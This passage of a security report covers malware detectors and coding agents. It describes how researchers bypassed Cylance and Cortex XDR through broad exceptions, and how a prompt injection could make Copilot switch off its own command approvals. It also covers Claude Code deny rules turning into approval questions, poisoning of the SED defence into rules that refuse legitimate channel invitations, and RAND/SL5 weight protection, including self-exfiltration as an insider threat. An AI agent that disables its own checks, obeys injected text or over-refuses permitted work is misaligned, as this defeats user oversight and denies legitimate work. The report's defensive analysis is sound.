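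|---|---|---|---|
| Hides part of its code | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| Monitors the keyboard | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Encrypts the user's documents | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| Contains the game's text | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| **Total** | **+500** | **−900** | **+100** |

The exception stops the false alarm, but it also lets malware through. All the possible evidence against a file adds up to 900 points, so an exception worth 1,000 always outweighs it. Adding more kinds of evidence would help only if the total could exceed 1,000. One permission here overrides all the warnings, which is the reverse of Cedar's approach.

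Reducing the bonus to 600 would help somewhat, because the game would still pass with 100 points and the malware would fail with −300. But a password thief that hid its code and monitored the keyboard, without touching any documents, would score the same as the game if it included the game's text.

A narrower exception would cancel only the two penalties that caused the false alarm. The game would score zero and pass, while the malware that encrypts documents would score −400 however much text it copied. The password-stealing malware would still pass. To block it, the vendor could grant the exception only to files with a valid digital signature from the game's publisher, a cryptographic mark that nobody else can produce for an altered file. This is like taking a booking date from the airline's records instead of from the passenger.

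KuppingerCole argues that Cylance should have dealt with false alarms through better training, because overrides defeat the purpose of a learned detector. But according to Skylight Cyber, retraining may have introduced the bias into the network. Training is therefore not a safeguard unless someone also tests whether a few features can dominate the result. Skylight Cyber recommended a hybrid product that uses a model to catch unfamiliar malware and traditional methods to check the model's conclusions. According to Permeh, Cylance already had some of those methods, but they could not override the network's decision.

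VPNCentral's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* describes a more recent case involving written rules. The security firm InfoGuard Labs studied Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks product that watches company computers for suspicious behaviour. The vendor had encrypted the rules, but InfoGuard recovered them from the installed software. It found a broad exception for commands that mentioned one trusted location, which let an attacker avoid about half of the behavioural detections by including that text in a command.

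InfoGuard reported the problem in July 2025 and says that Palo Alto Networks fixed it at the end of February 2026. Palo Alto Networks changed how it generated the encryption key and removed the broad exceptions. InfoGuard considered the second change more important, but warned that narrower exceptions might remain. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR and Traps Content Update Release Notes (Version 2160)* (2026) describe the changes to its detection rules as work on compatibility and coverage, so a customer reading them would not have learned that the old rules had a security flaw.

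### Whether keeping the rules secret helps

Secrecy did give some protection in 2019. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and his colleague had also tried to get a product from CrowdStrike, a competitor, but that it was harder to obtain. They chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. A vendor that limits access and scrambles its code can therefore lead some people to choose other products and delay others, which gives the vendor more time to find and fix mistakes.

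That delay is getting shorter. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes an internal study of five commercial security products by the consultancy TrustedSec. With language models, work that had taken skilled specialists weeks took days. The models mapped the software, summarised it and compared versions, while people checked the findings. Elze doesn't name the products or give separate timings, so how much time the models saved is uncertain. Skylight Cyber had also needed only a week without language models. The larger change may be that more people can do this work, since Elze reports that it now requires much less knowledge of each product.

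Other software has become easier to read too. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, a workplace-chat program, and Finder, Apple's file browser, from the versions that customers install.

Such tools can examine much of a security product. Elze lists detection rules, trusted paths and publishers, scoring thresholds, small scripts and entire models, all stored on or near the protected computer. The settings that control which checks run are often readable too, and an attacker who has them can choose the least monitored route before doing anything suspicious. Comparing two versions of a product also reveals fixes the vendor did not announce.

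According to Elze, restricting sales does little to stop this because copies turn up in customer trials, public code repositories and university download sites. The restrictions mainly hinder independent researchers, who might otherwise report flaws. Elze calls protection that depends on hidden logic "temporary friction".

Vendors can use language models to examine their own products, and they have the advantage of having the source code. But they have to test each repair and release it gradually, which Elze says can take weeks or months, while an attacker can use a discovery within days. The seven months between InfoGuard's report and the Cortex repair fit that estimate. BlackBerry moved much faster, though it was responding to a public disclosure.

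Some vendors no longer keep their detection logic secret. Elastic, which sells a competing product, published the protection logic its software uses on Windows, macOS and Linux, as Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* explains. After outside researchers examined its rules, Elastic said that nothing could stop a sufficiently dedicated person from reading them. This shows that a vendor can sell a detector with public rules, but not that the detector catches as much malware as it would if the rules were secret.

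A malware detector cannot satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle as fully as the refund rule does, because a malware author controls almost everything in the file and can revise it in response to any published rule. Keeping the rules secret therefore has some value, provided other defences still work after the rules leak. Elze recommends allowing only approved programs to run, monitoring the sign-in system for stolen logins, and planting decoy files and accounts that no honest user would touch.

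### When a server helps

A vendor can also move the decision to a server, so that the model and its exceptions never reach the customer's computer. An attacker can then only submit files and observe the verdicts, and the vendor can log and limit those attempts. The vendor can also fix flaws faster. By 21 July 2019, BlackBerry had corrected its cloud-based scoring, but installed copies still had to wait a few days for an update.

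Attackers can still evade a model they cannot see. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a case in which researchers altered malicious files to fool a stand-in model, and most of the files also fooled the real one. A disconnected laptop also cannot reach a model on a server, so its software must decide locally, with logic that an attacker can read, or else allow or block files without checking them.

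A server helps most when it also holds facts the attacker cannot change, such as the airline's booking records. A server that scans for malware has only the attacker's file, and copied text can mislead a biased model there as it does on a laptop. BlackBerry had to repair Cylance's cloud scoring as well as its installed software.

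## Permission rules that were skipped, rewritten or badly learned

The researchers who bypassed Cylance read its exceptions but did not change them. Other attacks change a system's rules or get the system to change them itself. Coding agents, which are language models that edit a software project and run commands in it, are especially exposed because their permission rules are usually stored in files on the same computer.

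### An agent that could switch off its own approvals

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Its agent mode normally asked the developer for approval before running a command. One entry in the project's settings file could turn off these requests, and until August 2025 the agent could edit that file without asking. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, an account by one of the people who found the flaw, the agent's edits were saved directly to disk, so the developer could not review them first. The new setting took effect immediately.

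An indirect prompt injection in a source file or web page could therefore make the agent remove its own approval rule. The attacker could then run commands on the developer's computer and take control of it. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations on Windows, macOS and Linux included it.

The approval check ran in ordinary code, outside the model, and followed its settings correctly. The mistake was to keep those settings where the model could write to them, because a component must not be able to edit the rules that bind it. An airline would not give its assistant a tool for editing the refund rule, but a general file-editing tool lets the assistant do the same thing if the rule is in a file it can write to.

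MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists it as CVE-2025-53773 and rates its severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10. An attacker needs no account on the victim's machine and can do serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score would be higher if the attack did not require the victim to do something, such as ask the agent to work on a poisoned file. A day after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. But Embrace The Red warned that hidden instructions could spread from project to project as developers shared code.

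Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and at least two other researchers had found it too. The fix came out on 12 August.

Embrace The Red had also found other files in the project folder that the agent could edit to similar effect, including the settings of other coding agents, so protecting a single setting would have left those files unprotected. The following month, GitHub (2025) announced a setting that lets developers list the kinds of file an agent must ask before editing. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a similar list, which by default covers editor settings, version-control data and files that control how a project is built. The last matching entry in that list applies, so a broad permission added at the bottom can cancel a protection higher up. Cedar avoids this because a "forbid" rule overrides any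 permission, regardless of order.

GitHub also tightened access to files outside the project. The Stack reports that VS Code users must now confirm before these files are read or written. That would not have stopped the attack on Copilot's settings, because the settings file was inside the project.

Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that requiring approval for edits to sensitive files does not guarantee that a command or another tool will not change them. The University of Vermont gives its staff similar advice about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's file tools and shell commands reach the same files by different routes, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other, though isolation by the operating system can cover both.

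### When a refusal turns into a question

Claude Code did not enforce its users' deny rules on unusually long commands and asked for permission instead, because Anthropic had limited the number of checks to reduce costs, according to Adversa's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026). SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports that Anthropic already had an internal fix. The early April release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* list a fix for deny rules that weakened when Claude Code could not interpret a command. That entry names only the tool for PowerShell, a Windows command language, so it may not be the whole fix.

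Claude Code's permission rules can allow an action, ask the user about it or deny it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a command has several parts, one denied part blocks the whole command, and the command runs without asking the user only if every part is allowed. These guarantees depend on the program checking the whole command, because a deny rule could match a part it didn't check.

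Asking the user is often a safe compromise when a developer is at the keyboard. But the developer wrote the deny rule so that she would not have to judge each case. When a long command appears with a request for approval, she may reasonably assume that it matched none of her deny rules.

Many coding agents run unattended. A software company might have an agent test and repair its code overnight in a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that may also hold the credentials for publishing the product. If the agent asks for permission to do something, the pipeline can wait until morning, refuse the action or go ahead. An operator who has switched off permission requests to keep jobs from stalling has chosen to let the agent go ahead. If a flaw then turns a denial into a permission request, the action is approved even though nobody changed the rule. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves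 deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) accordingly treats the flaw as a problem for automated work.

To fail closed in a pipeline, a system has to treat an unanswered permission question as a refusal. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates*, tested this by giving Claude Code permission to write in one folder, running it without a user present, and requesting one file in that folder and another in a folder of the same name elsewhere. Claude Code created the first file but not the second, a request that would have prompted a question in an interactive session. This is the right behaviour, though each case was tried only once.

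The same update closed several gaps between the permission checker and the shell, the program that runs commands. The two interpreted some commands that redirect data differently, so the checker could approve a command as harmless and the shell could then do something else. Claude Code no longer approves those commands automatically. It also asks for permission before running any command longer than 10,000 characters, however harmless it looks.

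A check can also reach the right decision and have no effect. Claude Code lets developers add their own checks, called hooks, that run before a tool call. Ishikawa lists a bug in which a hook refused an action but Claude Code failed open, letting the action proceed because the hook's accompanying output was in the wrong format.

Anthropic (2026) added several other ways to fail closed during the year, according to its changelog. In March it introduced a setting that makes Claude Code exit with an error if its sandbox cannot start, instead of running without one. On 3 November it gave developers who build on its software an option to block an action when their own check fails. On 6 November it added a setting that denies any tool call that would wait for a person and lets the agent carry on with other work. Operators have to turn these options on, so an older pipeline that nobody has updated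 may still fail open.

Other products use similar words for weaker rules. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that marking a terminal command as "false" in VS Code only makes it require approval, although the word sounds like a ban. Some read-only or sandboxed commands can run before the editor checks these rules. Anyone moving a pipeline from one agent to another therefore has to test what each refusal does when no one is there to give approval.

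Failing closed can block legitimate work. One of the bugs that Ishikawa lists made scheduled tasks reject their own instructions as untrusted input. Operators who see enough of these failures will be tempted to switch the checks off. Refusing a single action is usually better than stopping the whole job, especially if the agent gets an explanation. Hong and colleagues saw agents recover from such refusals in the airline tests.

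### A defence that learned too broad a rule

People wrote the rules for Copilot and Claude Code, but some newer defences generate their own. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, a system that turns each successful attack into a rule against later ones without changing the agent's weights.

Before each task, SED uses embeddings to compare the user's request with its stored rules. It picks the three closest rules, at most two from the same group, and adds them to the system prompt along with the general rules that cover them. The agent can read these rules while it works but cannot change them. When it finishes, a language model reads the full record of the task and judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, another model call writes a rule that describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. SED then merges the new rule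 with an existing one or files it in a tree, with general rules above specific ones.

On AgentDojo, the rules cut the success rate of targeted prompt injections against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49.0% to 0.42%, while the best competing defence reduced it to 3.7%. Success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks stayed at 89.7%. SED also held up fairly well against adaptive attackers. One automated method of talking models into harmful answers succeeded 50% of the time without a defence and 7.8% with SED. However, the rules may also have made the model slightly too cautious, as its score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

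SED's rules, unlike a rule engine's, are sentences in a prompt. One model writes them and another has to interpret them. Either model can make errors, and an attacker may be able to cause them.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested this on AgentDojo's simulated workplace-chat service. They hid an instruction in material that the agent would read, asking it to add an outsider to a private channel. When the agent obeyed, SED's judge correctly recognised the harm and SED wrote a rule. There were two lessons it could draw:

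```
Narrow:  do not change a channel's members because retrieved content asks for it
Broad:   treat changes to a channel's members as unsafe
```

Both rules stop the attack, but the broad one also stops an employee from inviting a colleague. Cylance's exception for games was also too broad, but it had the opposite effect and let malware in.

Noor and Jiang tested an agent running on Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter open model, and used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for SED's judge and rule writer. In SED's published code, the AgentDojo test uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from. A company would have no such key, so Noor and Jiang let SED's judge decide. They compared two versions of SED's memory. Both included an ordinary prompt injection, but only the second included the membership attack. They then froze each memory and gave the agent five legitimate requests to add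 or invite people, repeating the whole experiment ten times.

With the clean memory, the agent completed all 50 requests. After the single hostile episode, it completed 18 (36%) and refused at least one legitimate request in each of the ten runs. It still completed every unrelated task, probably because SED retrieves rules that resemble the request, and a rule about channel members has little in common with those tasks. The original prompt injection failed in all 60 attempts, so an operator who measured only blocked attacks would have missed the problem.

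A repeat batch of ten runs gave 52% instead of 36%. The 95% confidence intervals (38% to 65% and 24% to 50%) overlap, and Noor and Jiang attribute the gap to variation in the service that ran the models. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the five requests in each run share one learned memory and tend to fail together. The number of affected runs is a steadier measure, and it was ten out of ten both times.

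Feeding SED more hostile episodes did not broaden the rule further. Later harmless use weakened the rule's effect, and success recovered to roughly 60% to 65%, but SED never deleted it. Requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

#### Models that resisted

The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, since otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried two injections, one in workplace chat and one in banking, eight times each per model. Nemotron followed 15 of 16 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed 13. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed none of 16 banking injections in a separate test, but the paper gives no figure for it in workplace chat.

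These are small samples. If p is the true chance that a model obeys, the chance of seeing no success in 16 independent attempts is

(1 − p)¹⁶,

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 17%. A rate far below that could still matter, because an attacker can keep trying.

Still, the result limits the threat. An attacker can corrupt SED through the same agents that it could protect most from prompt injection, so a company whose model already resists these injections faces less risk from SED, though it also benefits less.

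SED can still learn a bad rule with no attacker present. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes classed legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. SED could then write a rule against those actions. They did not measure how often this happens.

#### Direct attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried five ways to corrupt SED more directly, and all failed. In one, they tried to get an attacker's instruction copied into a stored rule, but the rule writer described the attack in general terms and left the instruction out. In another, they filled the memory with other entries to crowd out a useful rule, but SED selects rules by relevance, so the useful one stayed near the top. In a third, they added related rules, hoping SED would combine them into an unsafe general rule, but it kept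 or strengthened the protection.

The other two attacks targeted the judge. False reports of harm in a tool's output did not fool it in any of ten cases, because it based its verdicts on what the agent had done. It also detected all three cases in which several innocent-looking steps added up to harm. With so few cases tested, an attacker who kept revising the attempts might still fool it. But the successful attack needed no forged evidence. The judge correctly identified real harm, and a model then generalised wrongly from that one example.

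#### Two repairs

The first repair gives the rule writer an example of legitimate behaviour matched to the attack, so that it can identify the difference. The idea comes from an earlier defence called Membrane, which had a similar weakness. When its designers corrupted 20% of its stored experience, attack success rose only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.5%, but false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

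For the second repair, Noor and Jiang built a check for each new rule before SED saves it. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind, using new names and channels, and tests whether the rule would block them. Separately, ordinary code looks for rules that forbid an action, such as inviting someone, regardless of where the request came from. If either test shows that the rule is too broad, the rule writer gets up to two chances to narrow it, and the narrower version must still catch the original attack.

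| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Clean memory | 100% | 100% |
| After the hostile episode, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the check on new rules | 88% | 60% |

The original attack failed in all 60 attempts under every poisoned condition, so neither repair weakened the defence against it. Neither repair is clearly better overall, because a different one scored higher on each model and the intervals for Nemotron overlap. The gpt-oss figures also count only two kinds of request, which that model handles reliably with a clean memory. The check has the practical advantage that nobody has to supply the legitimate example by hand. Nemotron also completed requests to add several people at once more often with the check (eight of ten runs) than with the single example (three of ten).

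Of the 25 rules that the check examined for Nemotron, 15 were already narrow enough. The rule writer narrowed nine more, and one stayed too broad after two attempts. The check kept that rule because it still caught the attack, even though keeping it means refusing honest users. A company that cared more about availability could hold the rule back until a person had reviewed it.

The agent sometimes refused requests from the user even when the rule correctly made an exception for them, because they looked so much like the attack. Better wording may not fix this as long as a model applies the rule. If the chat service knows who made a request, ordinary code could check that person's authority and give the same answer every time. But the code would need a trustworthy record that the request came from the user and not from something the agent had read.

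### Controlling changes to rules

SED's agent could only read its rules during a task, and Noor and Jiang never touched the rule store. Read-only access would have prevented the Copilot attack, but when the agent's behaviour determines which rules the system writes next, the process that writes them also needs protection.

One approach is to settle the rules before the agent encounters anything hostile. In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts limits on files, commands and network addresses from the user's request, and the user confirms them before the agent calls its first tool. Sapien also writes its policy first, but without the user's approval. Across three benchmarks of injections in web pages and local files, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks that failed from at least 92.8% to 100%. Against hostile "skills", which are packages of instructions that users install,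 the share rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. The rules last for one task, so a bad rule does not carry over to the next, but the system also learns nothing from an attack.

#### Rules outside the agent's reach

An organisation can make its rules last by keeping the master copy where the agent has no permission to write. Anthropic offers centrally managed settings that neither users nor projects can override. Permissions that arrive inside a downloaded project take effect only after the user has chosen to trust it. Anthropic says Claude Code also never automatically approves writes to certain protected files, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission questions. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a way for administrators to stop Copilot from skipping those questions, which the 2025 attack had made it do.

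Centrally set rules restrict only the programs that enforce them. VS Code can also run Claude and OpenAI's Codex as agents, but these cannot enforce a company's Copilot settings. Microsoft therefore disables both agents when such settings apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

Add-ons can also bypass rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a type of add-on called a mod can approve a tool call that a deny rule blocks if the computer has neither managed settings nor a company login. Installing a mod is effectively a rule change and deserves the same review.

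#### Approval by a person

By default, GitHub requires human approval before a project's automated workflows run on changes proposed by the version of Copilot that works on GitHub's servers. It asks reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the workflow files, since these files control what runs next and with which credentials. Owners can turn the approval step off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain the power to alter the project.

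Approval helps only if reviewers can see what they are approving. Since October 2026, Claude Code has not let users approve a previously blocked call that is too long to display in full. Microsoft advises developers to read the command, path or address rather than rely on the agent's explanation. To review a learned rule, a person would need to see the proposed wording, the episode that prompted it and examples of requests it would block. An administrator who saw a rule against changing a channel's members would probably have noticed the problem at once. Noor and Jiang's ten runs produced only 25 rules to review, but a large service under constant attack could produce far more than people would read carefully.

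#### Tests with legitimate requests

Automatic tests can reduce that load. A useful test set contains both attacks the rule should stop and ordinary requests it should let through. Ishikawa's two files were a small example, testing one write that should succeed and one that should fail. Yu and colleagues did the same on a larger scale by replaying old conversations, and caught the reversed billing rule.

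By the same arithmetic as before, a rule that blocks none of eight representative ordinary requests could still block up to about 31% of real ones. With 300 requests, the limit falls to about 1%. An airline has thousands of past refunds to test with, and these are more realistic than requests invented by a model. But they would not include anything new, such as a type of ticket the airline had just introduced.

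The process that writes the rules can also account for usefulness. SED learns only from harmful episodes, so nothing in its design corrects it when it refuses legitimate work. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a defence that revises itself when the agent causes harm or fails at its task, and aims for the smallest change that solves the problem. With HARD, the success rate was 91.9% to 95.0% on harmless tasks and 1.0% to 15.4% for four kinds of attack. However, HARD learns from tasks that contain attacks, so it could miss a rule that interferes only with everyday requests. It would still need a separate test on those.

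#### Versions and rollback

Some bad rules will pass every test, and an operator then needs to return to an earlier set. Anthropic lets teams keep Claude Code's permission settings in version control, which records each change and who made it. But restoring the text of the rules may not restore how they behaved. Before the July update that Ishikawa tested, permission to edit a folder could also cover every folder of the same name deeper in the project. After the update, the same rule covered only the top one. Teams therefore also have to record which version of the program interpreted their rules.

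With SED, an operator could save a copy of the memory before each new rule is added and restore it if legitimate requests began to fail. Restoring the old copy would also remove the new rule's protection, and an agent that had obeyed the hidden instruction once might well obey it again. It is safer to add a narrower rule at the same time and keep any sound rules that SED had learned since the copy was saved.

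Restoring the rules also does not undo what an agent did under the bad ones. Microsoft reminds developers that resetting their approvals does not cancel exposed credentials. After an attack like the one on Copilot, developers also have to replace any passwords and keys the agent could have read.

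## Protecting model weights: the RAND security levels and the SL5 standard

Stolen model weights are much harder to replace than a stolen password. How much that matters to a hybrid system depends on where its model comes from.

If an airline rents a model through a provider's interface, the secrecy of the weights matters mainly to the provider, which paid for the training, and to the public if someone who obtained the weights could use them to do serious harm. The integrity of the weights also matters to the airline, but it can only test the model's behavior, not inspect the weights.

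If the airline downloads an open-weight model, it doesn't need to keep the weights secret. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that guarding individual copies is pointless once a model is public. Attackers can download the same model and test prompt injections on it in private. The airline still has to make sure that the file it runs is the one the developer published.

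A model that the airline has privately fine-tuned, or trained further on its own material, needs both secrecy and integrity. If that material includes old customer conversations, the model may have memorised parts of them. If the airline started from an open-weight model, only its changes are secret. Developers often store such changes in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the original model.

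### RAND's five levels

RAND's report covers the theft of weights from the most advanced models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 routes an attacker could take. These include unpatched software, stolen logins, bribery, compromised suppliers and an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems. The experts estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight were probably feasible only for state-backed groups, so a company that worries only about criminals may not have considered them.

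Each security level (SL) is defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multifactor sign-in |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transport, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
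| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

A high security level requires protection against every kind of attack, because strong software security does not make up for a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server or an employee who takes bribes.

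The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes its lists as informed starting points, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

The levels also leave out much of what can go wrong in a hybrid system. RAND excluded integrity, availability and any prompt injection that does not lead to code execution. A laboratory could therefore reach SL5 and still sell a model that obeys an instruction hidden in a CV. The 2024 report also does not cover research know-how, which is harder to contain because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. A later RAND report defines five further levels for it.

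### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI laboratories, published a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, at which point its best model may be worth more for internal use than as a product.

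The draft puts that laboratory's work on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks. The weights sit there in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building and running only approved programs. The rooms are shielded against leaking radio signals and contain no wireless devices. People enter through paired interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present. Data from outside stays in a separate area until it passes screening for material meant to corrupt a model.

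Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to put in place. A company cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre into a shielded one. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, and laboratories can influence a chip only while it is being designed. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

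Because of this choice, the first draft, which supplements the US government's catalogue of security controls (NIST SP 800-53), omits most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would also need. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat, but contains no measures designed specifically for one. Thiergart and colleagues also list unsolved problems. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

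The draft does not cover selling access to customers either, since nothing on an SL5 network is open to the public. RAND had concluded that serving customers at SL5 would need more research. An airline therefore could not rent a model hosted on an SL5 network as the draft describes it, so any model it does rent has weaker protection.

### What levels laboratories have reached

No laboratory has published an independent rating, so the best current evidence is second-hand. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while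 *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. All three articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they do not confirm one another. A company with the reported rating can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state.

In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) gave what she called her own estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The two reports suggest slow progress, but they come from different people looking at different groups of companies. A laboratory also has to keep improving to stay at the same level, because attackers improve too.

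Companies' published plans give little detail. AI Lab Watch notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection rising from about SL2 to about SL4 as models become more capable, with SL4 recommended once people are mostly no longer involved in the research. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the framework does not specify the measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy refers to SL4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

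*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that progress is slow because each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society instead of the company that pays. It concludes that SL5 needs government money and powers. Public standards are at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, and by August it had published a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centres.

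### Restricting access and encrypting the weights

The cheapest way to protect the weights is to let fewer people and programs access them. Some experts told RAND that the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. A restricted interface eases this conflict by letting researchers run, measure and train the model without giving them a command to export the weights. Far more people can then work with the weights than can copy them.

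The SL5 draft applies the same principle to software. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Every program must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it runs there, and sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

An airline with a fine-tuned model can do a modest version of this by letting only one service load the weights and only one release process replace them, and by keeping copies off laptops. Thiergart said in 2025 that laboratory researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

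Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who takes a disk cannot read them without the key. Encryption in transit protects weights moving between machines. The SL5 draft requires links between buildings to use two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It also requires encryption between the AI chips inside a data centre. Stored embeddings are usually kept in a separate database and need their own protection.

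Neither kind of encryption protects the weights while they are in use. A chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the server may then read them from memory or take the key. Cylance had the same problem because its product included the key to its encrypted model.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that nothing else on the computer can read, including the operating system and the administrator's account. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

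The owner of the weights also needs to know that the distant machine really has such an area and is running the right software. Attestation is the procedure for proving this. If the airline runs its fine-tuned model in a rented data centre, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
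3. The airline's key server sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints and the number with a key that traces back to its identity key.
5. The key server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the fingerprints match approved software, and that the number is the one it sent. The number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
6. If every check passes, the key server encrypts the decryption key for the weights so that only the protected area can open it. Otherwise it withholds the key, and the system fails closed.

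Attestation shows which software started, not whether that software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read memory, the weights can leak even if attestation succeeds. Thiergart and colleagues also describe composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer combines several permitted operations to extract data. They suggest having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or limiting it to larger operations that someone has verified as a whole. They don't know whether either would work for everyday training and research.

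The hardware has weaknesses too. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many companies use for AI, rely on the protected area of a separate general-purpose processor for memory isolation and code checking, so a flaw in that processor can undermine the AI chip's security. Commercial designs are also not meant to stop physical attacks.

Physical attacks on confidential computing are a practical concern. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secrets including Intel attestation keys, which let them forge attestation reports and make work on an unprotected Nvidia chip look protected. This matters to an airline that uses confidential computing because it does not trust the data centre's staff, since those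 staff have the physical access the attack needs. Confidential computing protects better against a remote intruder, who can take over the operating system but cannot reach the circuit board.

### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, while most answers fill a few kilobytes. A cap on outgoing data can therefore let the answers through and still make theft slow. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time to move it is

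time = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second.

At 1 gigabit per second, that is 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it is 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The benefit depends heavily on what the attacker wants:

| What leaves the building | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
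| A 200-megabyte adapter | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| A billion tokens of text (about 4 gigabytes) | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |

A nine-day delay helps only if someone notices the theft within that time. The SL5 draft calls for a cap low enough to protect the weights even if nobody notices. A limit of about 250 kilobits per second would make a terabyte take a year to copy out. The draft requires the cap to be in hardware, because an intruder who had taken over a server could raise a limit set in software.

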